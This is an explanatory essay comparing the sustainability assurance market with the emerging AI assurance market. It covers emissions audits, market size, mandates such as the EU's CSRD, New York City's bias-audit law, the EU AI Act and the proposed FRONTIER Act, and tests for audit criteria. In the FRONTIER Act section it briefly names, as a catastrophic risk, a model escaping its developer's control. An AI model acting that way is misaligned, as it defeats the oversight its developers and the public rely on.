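# Lessons from sustainability assurance for the AI assurance industry

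## What an assurance engagement is, and the two markets compared

Assurance is a service in which an outside party checks a company's claim against stated criteria and publishes a conclusion for others to rely on. The most familiar example is a financial audit. Large companies now also hire outside firms to check what they publish about their greenhouse gas emissions, workforce and similar matters, which investors call sustainability or ESG (environmental, social and governance) information. In the newer field of AI assurance, firms test artificial intelligence systems and examine the companies that build or use them, so that customers, regulators and the public don't have to rely only on the maker's claims. According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the term "assurance" came from accountancy and later spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management.

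Companies began buying sustainability assurance before anyone had settled how to do the work or who was qualified to do it, which makes it a useful precedent for AI assurance. Researchers have since collected more than a decade of data on the results. Firms that sell AI assurance, and governments that want more of it, now face many of the same choices with far less evidence of their own.

### One emissions figure, from claim to conclusion

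Suppose a manufacturer reports that it emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year. An investor has no practical way to test the number, because the company holds the fuel invoices and controls access to the boilers. The company therefore hires an assurer. The arrangement has three parties: the company that makes the claim, the assurer that checks it, and the reader who relies on the result. *Sustainability Assurance* (Enriques, Romano and Tuch, 2025), a legal study of the trade in the United States and the European Union, describes the assurer as a gatekeeper, an intermediary that narrows the gap in knowledge between the maker of a claim and its audience. The assurer stakes its own reputation on the claim. The company chooses the assurer and pays its fee, and the reader usually has no contract with the assurer.

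The subject matter is what the assurer checks, in this case the year's emissions. The manufacturer's figure covers Scope 1 emissions, which come directly from sources the company owns or controls, and Scope 2 emissions, which come from producing the energy it buys.

The assurer also needs criteria, the written rules to check the figure against. These specify which sites and gases to include and how to convert fuel into tonnes. The choice of method can change the result substantially. *The State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure 2026* (Delmas, Arzumanov and colleagues, 2026) describes two accepted ways to calculate Scope 2 emissions. The market-based method reflects the company's own electricity contracts, while the location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the regional grid. A plant that buys wind power under contract in a coal-heavy region will have a low market-based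 figure and a high location-based one, and both can be correct. An assurer can confirm that the 100,000 tonnes follow from the company's stated method, but gives no opinion on whether that is a good result for such a company.

The assurer then gathers evidence. Gelfand (2024), in *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators' Attention*, an article for Stanford's business school, describes assurers visiting sites, reviewing documents and sifting through data. At a plant that runs on diesel, the assurer might compare the supplier's invoices with the quantity in the company's spreadsheet and recalculate the emissions. Burning ten million litres emits about 27,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at roughly 2.7 kilograms per litre. If a clerk has typed one million litres instead, the published total is about 24,300 tonnes too low. That is very likely a material misstatement, meaning an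 error or omission large enough to change a reader's decision. The assurer can catch a wrong entry fairly easily by checking it against the invoices, but a depot missing from the list of sites is harder to find because the spreadsheet has no entry to check.

If the company corrects the error before publication, the reader never learns of it. The reader sees the conclusion, a short statement that should identify the figure, the criteria and the professional standard the assurer followed. It also says whether the assurance is limited, which is a lighter check, or reasonable, which is comparable to a financial audit. Delmas and colleagues suggest that anyone who sees a claim of assurance ask who did the review, what standard they followed, and which data they reviewed.

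It also matters to whom the statement is addressed, because one meant only for the board does little for an investor. Shawn Shi, an accounting researcher who has studied thousands of American sustainability reports, notes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Explains the Rise of ESG Assurance?* (2024) that assurers increasingly address their statements to owners and other outsiders rather than to management or the board.

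### Advice, certification, accreditation and internal review

Several other services resemble assurance, and firms often sell them together. A consultant who helps the manufacturer set up its emissions records is giving advice. The consultant makes recommendations to the client but doesn't give outside readers a conclusion. When the manufacturer's own audit department checks the spreadsheet, it is doing an internal review. The review may be thorough, but the reviewers answer to the company whose claim they are checking.

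In certification, a body attests that a product, process, management system or person meets a standard. The manufacturer might hold a certificate for its energy-management system and still publish the wrong tonnage, because the certifier checked how the company organises the work but did not recalculate the total. Accreditation is official recognition that an organisation is competent to certify or verify others. In the UK, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants it.

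Writers on AI do not all use these words the same way. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the US, uses "certification" only for the recognition of individual professionals. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) applies the word to a firm's methods as well as its staff.

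Enriques and colleagues treat assurance as a form of verification in which the checker follows professional standards meant to ensure accuracy. Anyone can verify a number without following such standards. The UK government similarly says of AI that "without standards we have advice, not assurance." Applied strictly, that test would exclude much of what firms now sell as AI assurance because, according to the government's roadmap, the technical standards for AI systems and for checking them are still in development.

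The most confusing term is "third-party". Groves and colleagues call a company's check on itself first-party, a check by an assurer with a contract with the company second-party, and only a check by a reviewer with no such contract third-party. Accountants and most writers on AI call the hired assurer third-party as well. There is a good reason for the narrower definition, since a firm that depends on the company for its fee is in a weaker position than one that a government appoints. But under that definition nearly all sustainability assurance would count as second-party, which would make the literature on it hard to follow. From here on, "third-party assurance" means assurance by any outside body, including one the company pays. Cases where someone other than the company appoints the assurer are identified as such.

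### The market for sustainability assurance

In 2024, three-quarters of the large companies that reported sustainability information had at least some of it assured. This figure comes from *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026), which presents a yearly survey of about 1,400 companies in 22 jurisdictions by the International Federation of Accountants and two partner bodies. Morrison's *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (2026) puts the share at 51% in 2019. Among the 100 largest American companies, it was 88% in 2024.

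"At least some" is a very low threshold. IFAC's *Deep Dive Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2023), an earlier round of the same survey, counted a company as having obtained assurance if an outside firm had checked a single greenhouse gas number.

The main source for a longer record of American practice is the work of Shi, Brandon Gipper and Samantha Ross, who gathered about 4,000 reports published from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US-listed firms. Their best-known result is a rise in assurance from 16% to 46%, but accounts differ on whether these are shares of reports or of companies. Gelfand gives them as shares of ESG reports. The researchers present them alongside the share of S&P 500 companies that published a report at all, which was 38% in 2010 and 76% in 2020. This suggests that the assurance figures are also shares of companies.

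Shi's remark on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that assured reports were outpacing unassured ones in number fits the second reading better. If 46% of companies had assurance in 2020 and 76% published a report, then about 61% of reports had assurance. If the 46% were instead a share of reports, most reports would have been unassured.

Assurance nearly tripled in ten years when counted by company, but the share of reports with assurance rose only from about 42% to about 61%. Much of the growth came from companies that had not reported before.

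Growth continued after 2020. The Center for Audit Quality's *S&P 500 Companies' Sustainability Reporting and Assurance Practices* (2025) lists 362 companies with assurance or verification for 2023. All but two had their emissions checked, so the typical engagement in this market is similar to the manufacturer's. Delmas and colleagues found some form of assurance in 71% of the reports companies published in 2025, only two percentage points more than a year earlier.

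Financial audits belong almost entirely to accounting firms. Sustainability assurance has a more mixed set of suppliers:

- Accounting firms carried out 59% of engagements worldwide in 2024 but only 32% in the United States, according to IFAC.
- Engineering and environmental consultancies do most of the American work. Apex, a specialist consultancy, had more named S&P 500 clients than any other provider in the count by Delmas and colleagues.
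- Inspection and certification bodies such as Bureau Veritas and LRQA came to the field from shipping, where their forerunners surveyed vessels for insurers and owners.

Behind the leading names is a long tail. Delmas and colleagues counted 48 further providers with 2% of the market or less each.

Assurance practice varies as much as the suppliers do. Enriques and colleagues find no generally accepted standard for the work. American assurers follow rules from the accounting profession, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or AccountAbility, a consultancy-style body, and some use rules of their own. Companies also choose which numbers to submit for assurance. Shi reports that the share of disclosed metrics with assurance barely changed in the second half of the 2010s, because companies added new metrics about as fast as they had old ones checked. Morrison notes that assured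 sustainability information in the United States appeared on average 124 days after the financial audit report.

The weakest cases hardly count as assurance. Delmas and colleagues found 111 companies that claimed third-party assurance without naming the firm that gave it, so readers cannot assess whether the assurer was competent or independent. Each of these companies still adds as much to the headline percentage as one that publishes a full statement. The growth figures therefore measure how common claims of assurance have become and are a poor guide to how much checking took place.

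### The market for AI assurance

An emissions assurer mostly checks numbers about the past year. AI assurance covers a wider range of work, on both software and the organisation around it. In a bias audit, the assurer examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair differences, such as a hiring tool rejecting qualified women more often than qualified men. In red teaming, testers try to provoke the system into producing harmful outputs. A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, often across a large set of tasks.

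Other services focus more on documents and procedures. In a compliance audit, the assurer checks whether a company has followed the law and its own policies. In a conformity assessment, the assurer checks whether a product meets set requirements before it goes on the market. Management-system certification, against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company governs its AI work. As with the manufacturer's energy certificate, a company can be certified without anyone testing a particular model.

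Few of these services produce a published conclusion on their own. If red teamers only give the developer a list of faults, they have given advice. The British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body, comes closer with a service that assesses a client's algorithms, models and datasets. According to the UK government, it uses an international standard to measure bias consistently across clients.

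The UK government has made the most detailed attempt to size this market. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, puts the number of firms supplying AI assurance goods and services in the UK at 524, with about 12,500 employees. The department had commissioned the estimates from the consultancy Frontier Economics. The total breaks down as follows:

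| Kind of firm | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, such as professional services companies | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

The largest group consists of companies that build AI. DSIT defines the market to include consulting, training and software tools, so it counts a developer that sells a bias-testing tool or a firm that teaches clients to write an AI policy, even if that company has never given an independent conclusion. DSIT excludes non-profits and universities because they do not provide commercial services, although some of the best-known testers of advanced models are non-profits.

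The 84 specialists are therefore a better guide to the number of independent assurers than the 524, though many of them probably also sell advice and tools. A 2023 government study had identified only 17. The UK government concedes in its roadmap that third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the market. It also gives a figure of 161 UK-based assurance firms, without reconciling it with the 84 or the 524.

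The government's figure of £1.01 billion for 2024 is gross value added, the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in, so it is not comparable with fee income. The specialists account for £0.36 billion of it.

Forecasts of the AI assurance market's size in 2035 vary widely. In November 2024, DSIT forecast £6.53 billion by extending the previous five years' growth. Ten months later, the UK government forecast more than £18.8 billion if barriers to widespread AI adoption are reduced. Both documents started from the same 2024 figure of £1.01 billion, so the higher forecast reflects a more optimistic assumption about AI adoption, not evidence that companies were buying more assurance.

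### Why the two are comparable

In both sustainability and AI assurance, companies want outside backing for claims that are not financial, under criteria that are new and still changing. Enriques and colleagues cite research likening sustainability assurance today to financial auditing a century ago, and AI assurance is newer still. The comparison is weaker for emissions, which are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide, because AI safety has no equivalent unit. But sustainability reports also contain claims about working conditions, human rights and plans to reach net zero, and assurers of these claims face much the same difficulty as those who must decide whether an AI system is fair.

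Readers in both markets also struggle to tell a good check from a poor one. In principle, an assurer that approves false claims loses its reputation and then its clients. Enriques and colleagues argue that this works only if readers can test what the assurer approved and stand to lose money when it is wrong. Neither condition holds reliably for sustainability claims. The subject is technical, and most investors aren't trained in it. Some false claims, such as those about harm to a river, may cost the investor nothing. Some investors may even prefer not to check the claims, because they enjoy believing that their money does good.

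The second condition probably holds more often in AI, where a hospital or bank that buys a faulty system may itself bear the losses. The first seems weaker than in sustainability. The UK government calls the quality of the assurance on sale "currently unclear", and assurers report that clients withhold information needed to check their systems. Readers see only the published result, so they know even less. In focus groups for DSIT, members of the public relied on familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks to judge whether a technology was trustworthy, but no certification scheme for AI assurance was fully active in the UK at the time.

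## Where demand for assurance comes from

No federal law in the United States requires a company to have its emissions figures checked, yet most of the largest American companies pay for some sustainability assurance, partly because unchecked claims have little credibility. A manufacturer with careful records can have an outsider check them at modest cost and with less risk of an embarrassing correction than one with careless records. Investors can therefore treat a company's decision to buy assurance as some evidence that its records are careful, even if they never read the assurer's statement.

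### Assurance that no law requires

Brandon Gipper, Samantha Ross and Shawn Shi used their collection of S&P 500 reports to find out which companies buy assurance voluntarily. Gelfand recounts that no central database existed, so research assistants went through the reports of 750 companies by hand. They collected data on six environmental and five social metrics, ranging from greenhouse gas emissions to the racial and gender make-up of the workforce. The researchers could then see which numbers a company had submitted for checking in a given year.

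The most important factor was whether a company had adopted a reporting framework, an outside body's template for what to disclose. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), for example, publishes standards on a company's effects on the environment and society, and CDP sends companies an environmental questionnaire and grades their answers. Companies also followed their peers. The company characteristics that earlier researchers had stressed, mostly using older data from other countries, played only a minor role. This may be partly because every company in the S&P 500 is large, so size has little room to make a difference.

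Shi, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives two reasons for the link with frameworks. Frameworks refer to detailed measurement standards, which give the assurer criteria to check against. A company that adopts a framework also wants outsiders to believe it is serious, and a competent assurer helps convince them. CDP offers a more direct incentive by giving companies credit in its scores for having their emissions verified.

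These findings are correlations. A new head of sustainability might adopt GRI and hire an assurer in the same year without either decision causing the other. But the explanation based on criteria is persuasive, because an assurer cannot work without criteria.

Companies may also expect assurance to benefit them financially. In the same data, companies with assurance had better ESG ratings and more institutional shareholders. Enriques and colleagues cite earlier research that linked assurance to a lower cost of equity capital, the return that shareholders demand for holding the stock. Better-run companies might have had these advantages without assurance, but a finance director who believes assurance brings them has a reason to pay for it.

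None of this pushes companies to have much of their reporting checked. According to Center for Audit Quality figures cited by Enriques and colleagues, 283 S&P 500 companies used an assurer from outside the accounting profession for 2023. Of these, 214 had only greenhouse gas metrics checked, or those plus one to three others. Of the 87 that used an accounting firm, 66 bought similarly narrow assurance. In both groups, about three-quarters of companies had only a small part of what they published checked.

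No reporting framework for AI developers has the reach of GRI or CDP. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, but each writes its own, so adopting one doesn't commit a developer to an outsider's criteria or prompt it to hire an assurer. If the American evidence applies to AI, a shared reporting framework might increase voluntary demand for assurance more than appeals to individual companies would.

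### Sustainability mandates and their reversals

Some European governments created demand for assurance by requiring it. France's Grenelle II law of 2010 introduced outside verification of large companies' social and environmental reporting. Italy in 2016 and Spain in 2018 added their own requirements when they wrote an EU directive on non-financial reporting into national law. The directive let each government decide whether to require verification of the reports' content.

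Unlike American companies, companies under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), adopted in December 2022, can no longer choose which numbers to have checked. Enriques and colleagues explain that every EU-based company the directive covers must obtain an assurance opinion on all of its mandatory sustainability reporting. The opinion may come from an auditor or, where a member state allows it, from another independent provider that meets equivalent rules.

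The directive originally covered all large EU companies, most smaller listed ones and some foreign groups, roughly 50,000 in total. The first of them reported on the 2024 financial year. In April 2025 the EU postponed the obligation by two years for companies that had not yet started reporting, and in February 2026 it greatly narrowed the directive's scope. EU companies are now covered only if they have more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The EU also dropped a plan to raise the required level of assurance from limited to reasonable. Companies that remain in scope must still obtain assurance, so the reversal mainly reduced the number of buyers.

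In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024. It would have required many listed companies to disclose material Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions and to file an assurer's report on them. By Gelfand's count, the SEC cited work by Gipper and his colleagues nine times in the final rule. Shi argued that widespread voluntary assurance weakened the claim that a mandate would impose burdensome new costs.

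Shi's argument applies better to the companies in the sample than to the rest of the market. Those that had already bought assurance were probably the ones that found it cheapest or most useful. They were also far larger than many companies under the rule, which according to Gelfand covered companies with as little as $75 million of publicly traded equity.

The rule never took effect. The SEC suspended it in April 2024 while opponents challenged it in court, and stopped defending it a year later. The SEC then proposed withdrawing it, according to an accounting firm's summary in 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules* (June 2026). Chemnick (2026) reported in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* that public pension fund managers objected, arguing that the rule would give them information they cannot always get elsewhere. The comment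 period closed on 3 August 2026.

California's first deadline for reporting Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions came a week later, on 10 August 2026. The state's 2023 law, SB 253, applies to companies that do business there and have annual revenue above $1 billion. *SEC Climate Disclosure Rule Heads for Rescission as California's Reporting Deadline Arrives* (Duman, 2026) describes companies caught between the federal and state regimes. SB 253 also requires limited assurance, but the state's Air Resources Board did not insist on it for the first reports, so the assurance work the law creates will not start until 2027.

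These changes made it risky for assurers to invest ahead of demand. If a European firm trained staff to serve companies due to report on 2025, the April 2025 delay pushed that work back to 2027, and the narrower scope then removed most of the expected clients. An American firm that hired for the SEC rule got no mandated work from it. But ignoring the American market is also risky, since Enriques and colleagues expect that a future SEC might restore the rule or adopt a similar one.

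The damage probably differed between firms. A large accounting firm can move its staff back to financial audits, whereas a small specialist has no other work for them. Firms that had built their business on clients who bought assurance voluntarily had less at risk. AI assurers face a similar choice between relying on voluntary clients and relying on legal requirements, because most of the laws that would bring them work are recent, delayed or still under debate.

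### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the longest-running AI audit mandate. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit centres on the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 20% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.5. The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied and may keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

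For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have concluded that the law did not cover their tools, because the city's rules apply only where a tool's output carries more weight than any other factor or can overrule a human decision. An employer whose recruiters consider several factors can decide for itself that it is exempt, and doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", where outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

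An employer with a bad ratio also has a reason not to publish it, because the figure could help a rejected candidate sue, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

The city's enforcement did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints but had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because candidates rarely know that software rejected them.

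The sustainability mandates avoid this problem because outsiders can usually establish whether they apply. Anyone can look up whether a listed company exceeds a turnover threshold, and then notice if its assurance report is missing. Whether Local Law 144 applies depends on how an employer uses software internally, which is harder for outsiders to see. Although the law is mandatory, the employer in effect decides whether to buy assurance, much as it would in a voluntary market.

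### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, could create far more work for assurers. Before a provider can sell a high-risk AI system in the EU, the system must pass a conformity assessment covering areas such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking.

For most of these uses, however, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality-management system and technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. This is internal review rather than assurance, because no outside party is involved. Notified bodies, which are organisations that national governments designate to do such assessments, have a role in two main situations. The first is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, where the provider has not fully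 applied recognised technical standards. The second is AI inside products such as medical devices, where EU law already required an outside check.

The timetable has also slipped. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that providers need were not ready. During 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Assurers that had prepared for August 2026 were then in much the same position as those that had prepared for the CSRD.

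### The FRONTIER Act

American legislators have proposed a mandate for developers of the most advanced models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces the bill to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

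The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and is concerned with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might, for example, help someone to build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Developers above a certain size would need outside checks, and the largest would need two:

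| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Audit by a qualified firm | The same audit, plus assessment by a federally licensed verification organisation |
| What the assurer must decide | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework | Also whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
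| Minimum frequency | Yearly | Yearly for the audit, every six months for the assessment |

The developer would choose and pay the assurer for both checks. For the yearly audit, neither side could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor access to its records, systems and staff, and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that failed to obtain the audit would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

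Large developers would also have to register with the Department of Commerce, which would publish the list. Anyone could then compare the list with the published audit reports and see which developers had not published one. This would help to avoid a repeat of Local Law 144, after which few audits were published.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had backed state laws before, but first endorsed a federal requirement for third-party assessment in its statement of 15 September 2026. A mandate has some appeal for a company that expects to be audited anyway, since it imposes the same cost on competitors. Uniform national standards are another likely attraction. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors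 want them to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026). An assurer would be unwise to hire because of the FRONTIER Act alone, given what happened to firms that prepared for the SEC's rule.

### The White House accord

Demand from the largest AI developers is nevertheless about to rise without a statute requiring assurance. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed on voluntary safety commitments. These included independent audits, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists internal controls and board oversight.

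The September accord gave no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, after its AI task force had met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

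This demand is voluntary, but peer pressure is strong because six rivals made the same promise in public and each can see whether the others keep it. They also face political pressure, as none will want to be the one that disappoints the White House. The S&P 500 evidence suggests that such pressure can spread assurance quickly, so all six may well have an auditor by the new year.

It is much less clear what the auditors will do. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that audits have no completion deadline. The published commitments also don't specify which models the auditor will examine, how much access it will get, or whether anyone outside the company will see its conclusion. A company could fairly claim to have met the deadline whether it hired a firm to test its most capable unreleased model for several months or to read policy documents for two weeks.

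Sustainability assurance developed in the same way. Most large American companies bought some assurance under pressure from frameworks and peers, but each decided how much to buy, and most chose to cover only a few emissions metrics. The comparison has limits, because a government that can call six AI chief executives to a meeting might also ask to see their auditors' reports. Unless it does, or Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act, AI companies will decide how thorough their own audits are.

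### Mandates that arrive before criteria

A law can fix the scope of assurance, as the CSRD does, but critics of early mandates argue that a legislature can order an audit long before anyone knows how to do one well. Without agreed criteria, assurers fall back on what they can confirm, such as whether a policy exists and whether the right manager signed it. Companies learn to produce the documents, and the public sees a clean report and assumes someone tested the product. Assurance firms that have built a business on checking documents then have a reason to resist more demanding requirements.

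The EU's history lends this some support. According to Enriques and colleagues, the 2014 directive required auditors only to confirm that a company had supplied the non-financial information, not to check whether it was true. When the EU later required assurance of the content, it also wrote 284 pages of reporting standards. The detail gave assurers something to check, but it also made reporting expensive, and complaints about cost helped bring about the cuts of 2025 and 2026.

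AI assurance appears to have similar trouble. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked under Local Law 144. They found wide disagreement over who counted as a legitimate auditor, and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. The interviewees had a formula for the impact ratio but no settled view of which tools to apply it to or what should follow from a bad result.

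Evidence from emissions reporting points the other way. Gelfand reports that the quality of carbon figures improved more with assurance in countries that made it mandatory, including France, Italy and Spain, than where it was voluntary. Those countries introduced their mandates before an international standard for sustainability assurance existed, but companies had been able to use a common method for counting emissions, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, since 2001. This suggests that a mandate can come before assurance standards if what is being measured is already well defined.

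Catastrophic risk from AI is not well defined in that sense. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, using methods that the verifier proposes and the Department of Commerce approves. Neither the benefits nor the risks have a common unit of measurement. The drafters seem to have anticipated part of the problem, because the duty to obtain this assessment would begin a year after the department licenses the first verifier with capacity to take on clients, and would not begin if no applicant could show an adequate method.

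The yearly audit has less protection. Its criteria come from the developer's own framework, subject to minimum requirements that the department would have 180 days to write. Existing large developers would have to publish the framework and hire the auditor by the same deadline, one year after enactment. A developer that left both until the last day would have no record of compliance for its first auditor to examine. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) welcomes the bill but argues that oversight begins too late unless developers keep records as events happen and the verification is truly independent.

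The White House timetable puts the steps in an even less helpful order, because the six companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards for safety controls are due. An auditor who signs in December will have to agree on a scope and a fee without knowing what is in those standards, which the company paying for the audit will write.

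## What is checked, and against which criteria

A clean assurance report covers only the subject matter the assurer examined, measured against the criteria that applied. If the manufacturer with 100,000 tonnes of emissions has that figure checked, readers have no more reason to trust the accident rate on the next page of its report. If the criteria let the company leave out its two dirtiest plants, readers learn little about its emissions even from the checked figure.

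### Five tests for criteria

Sustainability assurance has written rules for deciding whether to accept an engagement. ISSA 5000, a standard that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued in 2024, requires the assurer to consider the subject matter and the criteria before starting work. The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how to do this but adds no requirements.

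The subject matter has to be something the assurer can identify, measure consistently and gather evidence about. A company's greenhouse gas emissions usually qualify, because they have accepted definitions and measurement methods. The company's effect on global temperature might not, because it is hard to separate from the effects of other emitters and of deforestation. Similarly, an AI assurer can measure how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests from a fixed list, but would struggle to measure whether the chatbot makes the world more dangerous.

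Criteria then have to pass five tests:

| Test | What suitable criteria do | Emissions criteria that fail | AI criteria that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Produce information that helps readers decide | An oil company counts only emissions from its own operations, although investors also ask about the fuel it sells | A hospital needs to know how many tumours a program misses, but the criteria measure only its speed |
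| Completeness | Leave out nothing material | The rules don't say whether leased depots count | The rules cover a chatbot's answers in English, although half its users write in Spanish |
| Reliability | Let different assurers reach reasonably consistent results | Each plant picks its own factor for converting fuel into tonnes | The assurer must look for "harmful" answers, with no definition of harm |
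| Neutrality | Cover unfavourable results as well as favourable ones | Each year the company uses the market-based or location-based method, whichever gives the lower figure | The developer runs ten safety tests and reports the six that the model passed |
| Understandability | Let readers find the main points and judge their importance | The company subtracts carbon offsets and publishes only the net figure | The developer says its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, but not how many arrive |

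Reliability is probably the hardest of these for AI assurance. Suppose a hiring tool scores 100 men and 100 women. Sixty men and 48 women score above 50, and 20 men and 8 women score above 80. An assurer who counts everyone above 50 as selected gets an impact ratio for women of 0.8. Another who counts only those above 80 gets 0.4. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only because the criteria didn't define "selected".

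An assurer may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised body that followed an open process. When a company writes its own criteria, as the leading AI developers do in their safety frameworks, it may choose ones that make it look good. The IAASB guide therefore suggests asking why the company needed its own criteria, how it developed them and whether it considered its readers' needs. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are normally unsuitable for limited assurance too, even though limited assurance is a lighter check.

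Readers also need to see the criteria, and companies reporting on sustainability have not always made that easy. Researchers at Oxford's Saïd Business School, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, studied the 2020 and 2021 reports of companies in the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London. Admiral, an insurer, had obtained assurance from the Carbon Trust, a consultancy, but the researchers couldn't find the assurance statement online and eventually got a copy by messaging Admiral's social media team. The statement was meant to be read alongside a "footprint document", which Admiral would not release because it contained internal data. The company offered to answer questions about the document instead.

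### Which figures companies have assured

Of the 11 environmental and social metrics that Gipper, Ross and Shi coded, companies most often had greenhouse gas emissions assured. They had social metrics assured less often, although employee safety was assured more often than most other social metrics, according to Shi's article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Yet social metrics were the fastest-growing part of companies' reports.

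Gipper suggested to Gelfand that companies favour environmental metrics because they are easier to quantify and because financial regulators have emphasised them more. The exception for employee safety fits the first explanation, since injuries are also easy to count. The pattern also appeared outside the United States. For 2019 to 2021, IFAC (2023) found that companies outside the G20 economies had less assurance than reporting in every category except greenhouse gases.

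Even for emissions, assurance is less common further from the company's own sites. Scope 3 emissions arise elsewhere in a company's value chain, for example when suppliers make its materials or customers use its products. In the Center for Audit Quality's data for 2023, more than 340 S&P 500 companies reported the most common Scope 3 categories, such as business travel and purchased goods, but only a little over 180 had them assured.

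Some companies had very few of their metrics checked. Taylor Wimpey, a British housebuilder, published nearly 100 non-financial metrics in its 2020 report, and the Carbon Trust checked three of them: Scope 1 emissions, Scope 2 emissions and energy data. Its assurance did not cover safety on building sites. Experian, a credit-reporting company, spread its metrics over 11 pages and had the accounting firm PwC check four. Experian marked those four with a superscript "A", which the Oxford researchers found only in the very small print.

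A company can have honest reasons for having only part of its report assured. The IAASB guide says that a company new to reporting may have sound records for only part of its report, and may reasonably start by having that part assured. But it also states that an engagement lacks a rational purpose if it excludes the topics most relevant to readers. It describes a mining company that reports on some of the United Nations' development goals but omits the one on life below water. An assurer who doesn't know that the mine could be contaminating water may not question the omission.

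There is some evidence that the topics a company chooses to have assured are related to its environmental performance. *Is ESG Assurance a Genuine Signal of Sustainability?* (2025), a working paper, covers 598 companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index from 2017 to 2022. It classifies each company's assured topics as material or immaterial, using the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) map of the issues that matter financially in each of 77 industries. Companies with more assurance on material topics filed more green patents, used less energy and water, and produced less waste. Those with more assurance on immaterial topics filed fewer green patents and had higher emissions and resource use.

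The researchers suspect companies with a lot of immaterial assurance and little material assurance of greenwashing, but the correlations are not enough to support this. The SASB map also focuses on financial effects, so water pollution could count as immaterial even if a company had it checked because local residents were worried. EU law would treat the topic differently. Enriques and colleagues explain that information is material under EU law if it matters to the company's finances or concerns a serious effect on people or the environment, whereas under US securities rules it is material only if it matters to investors.

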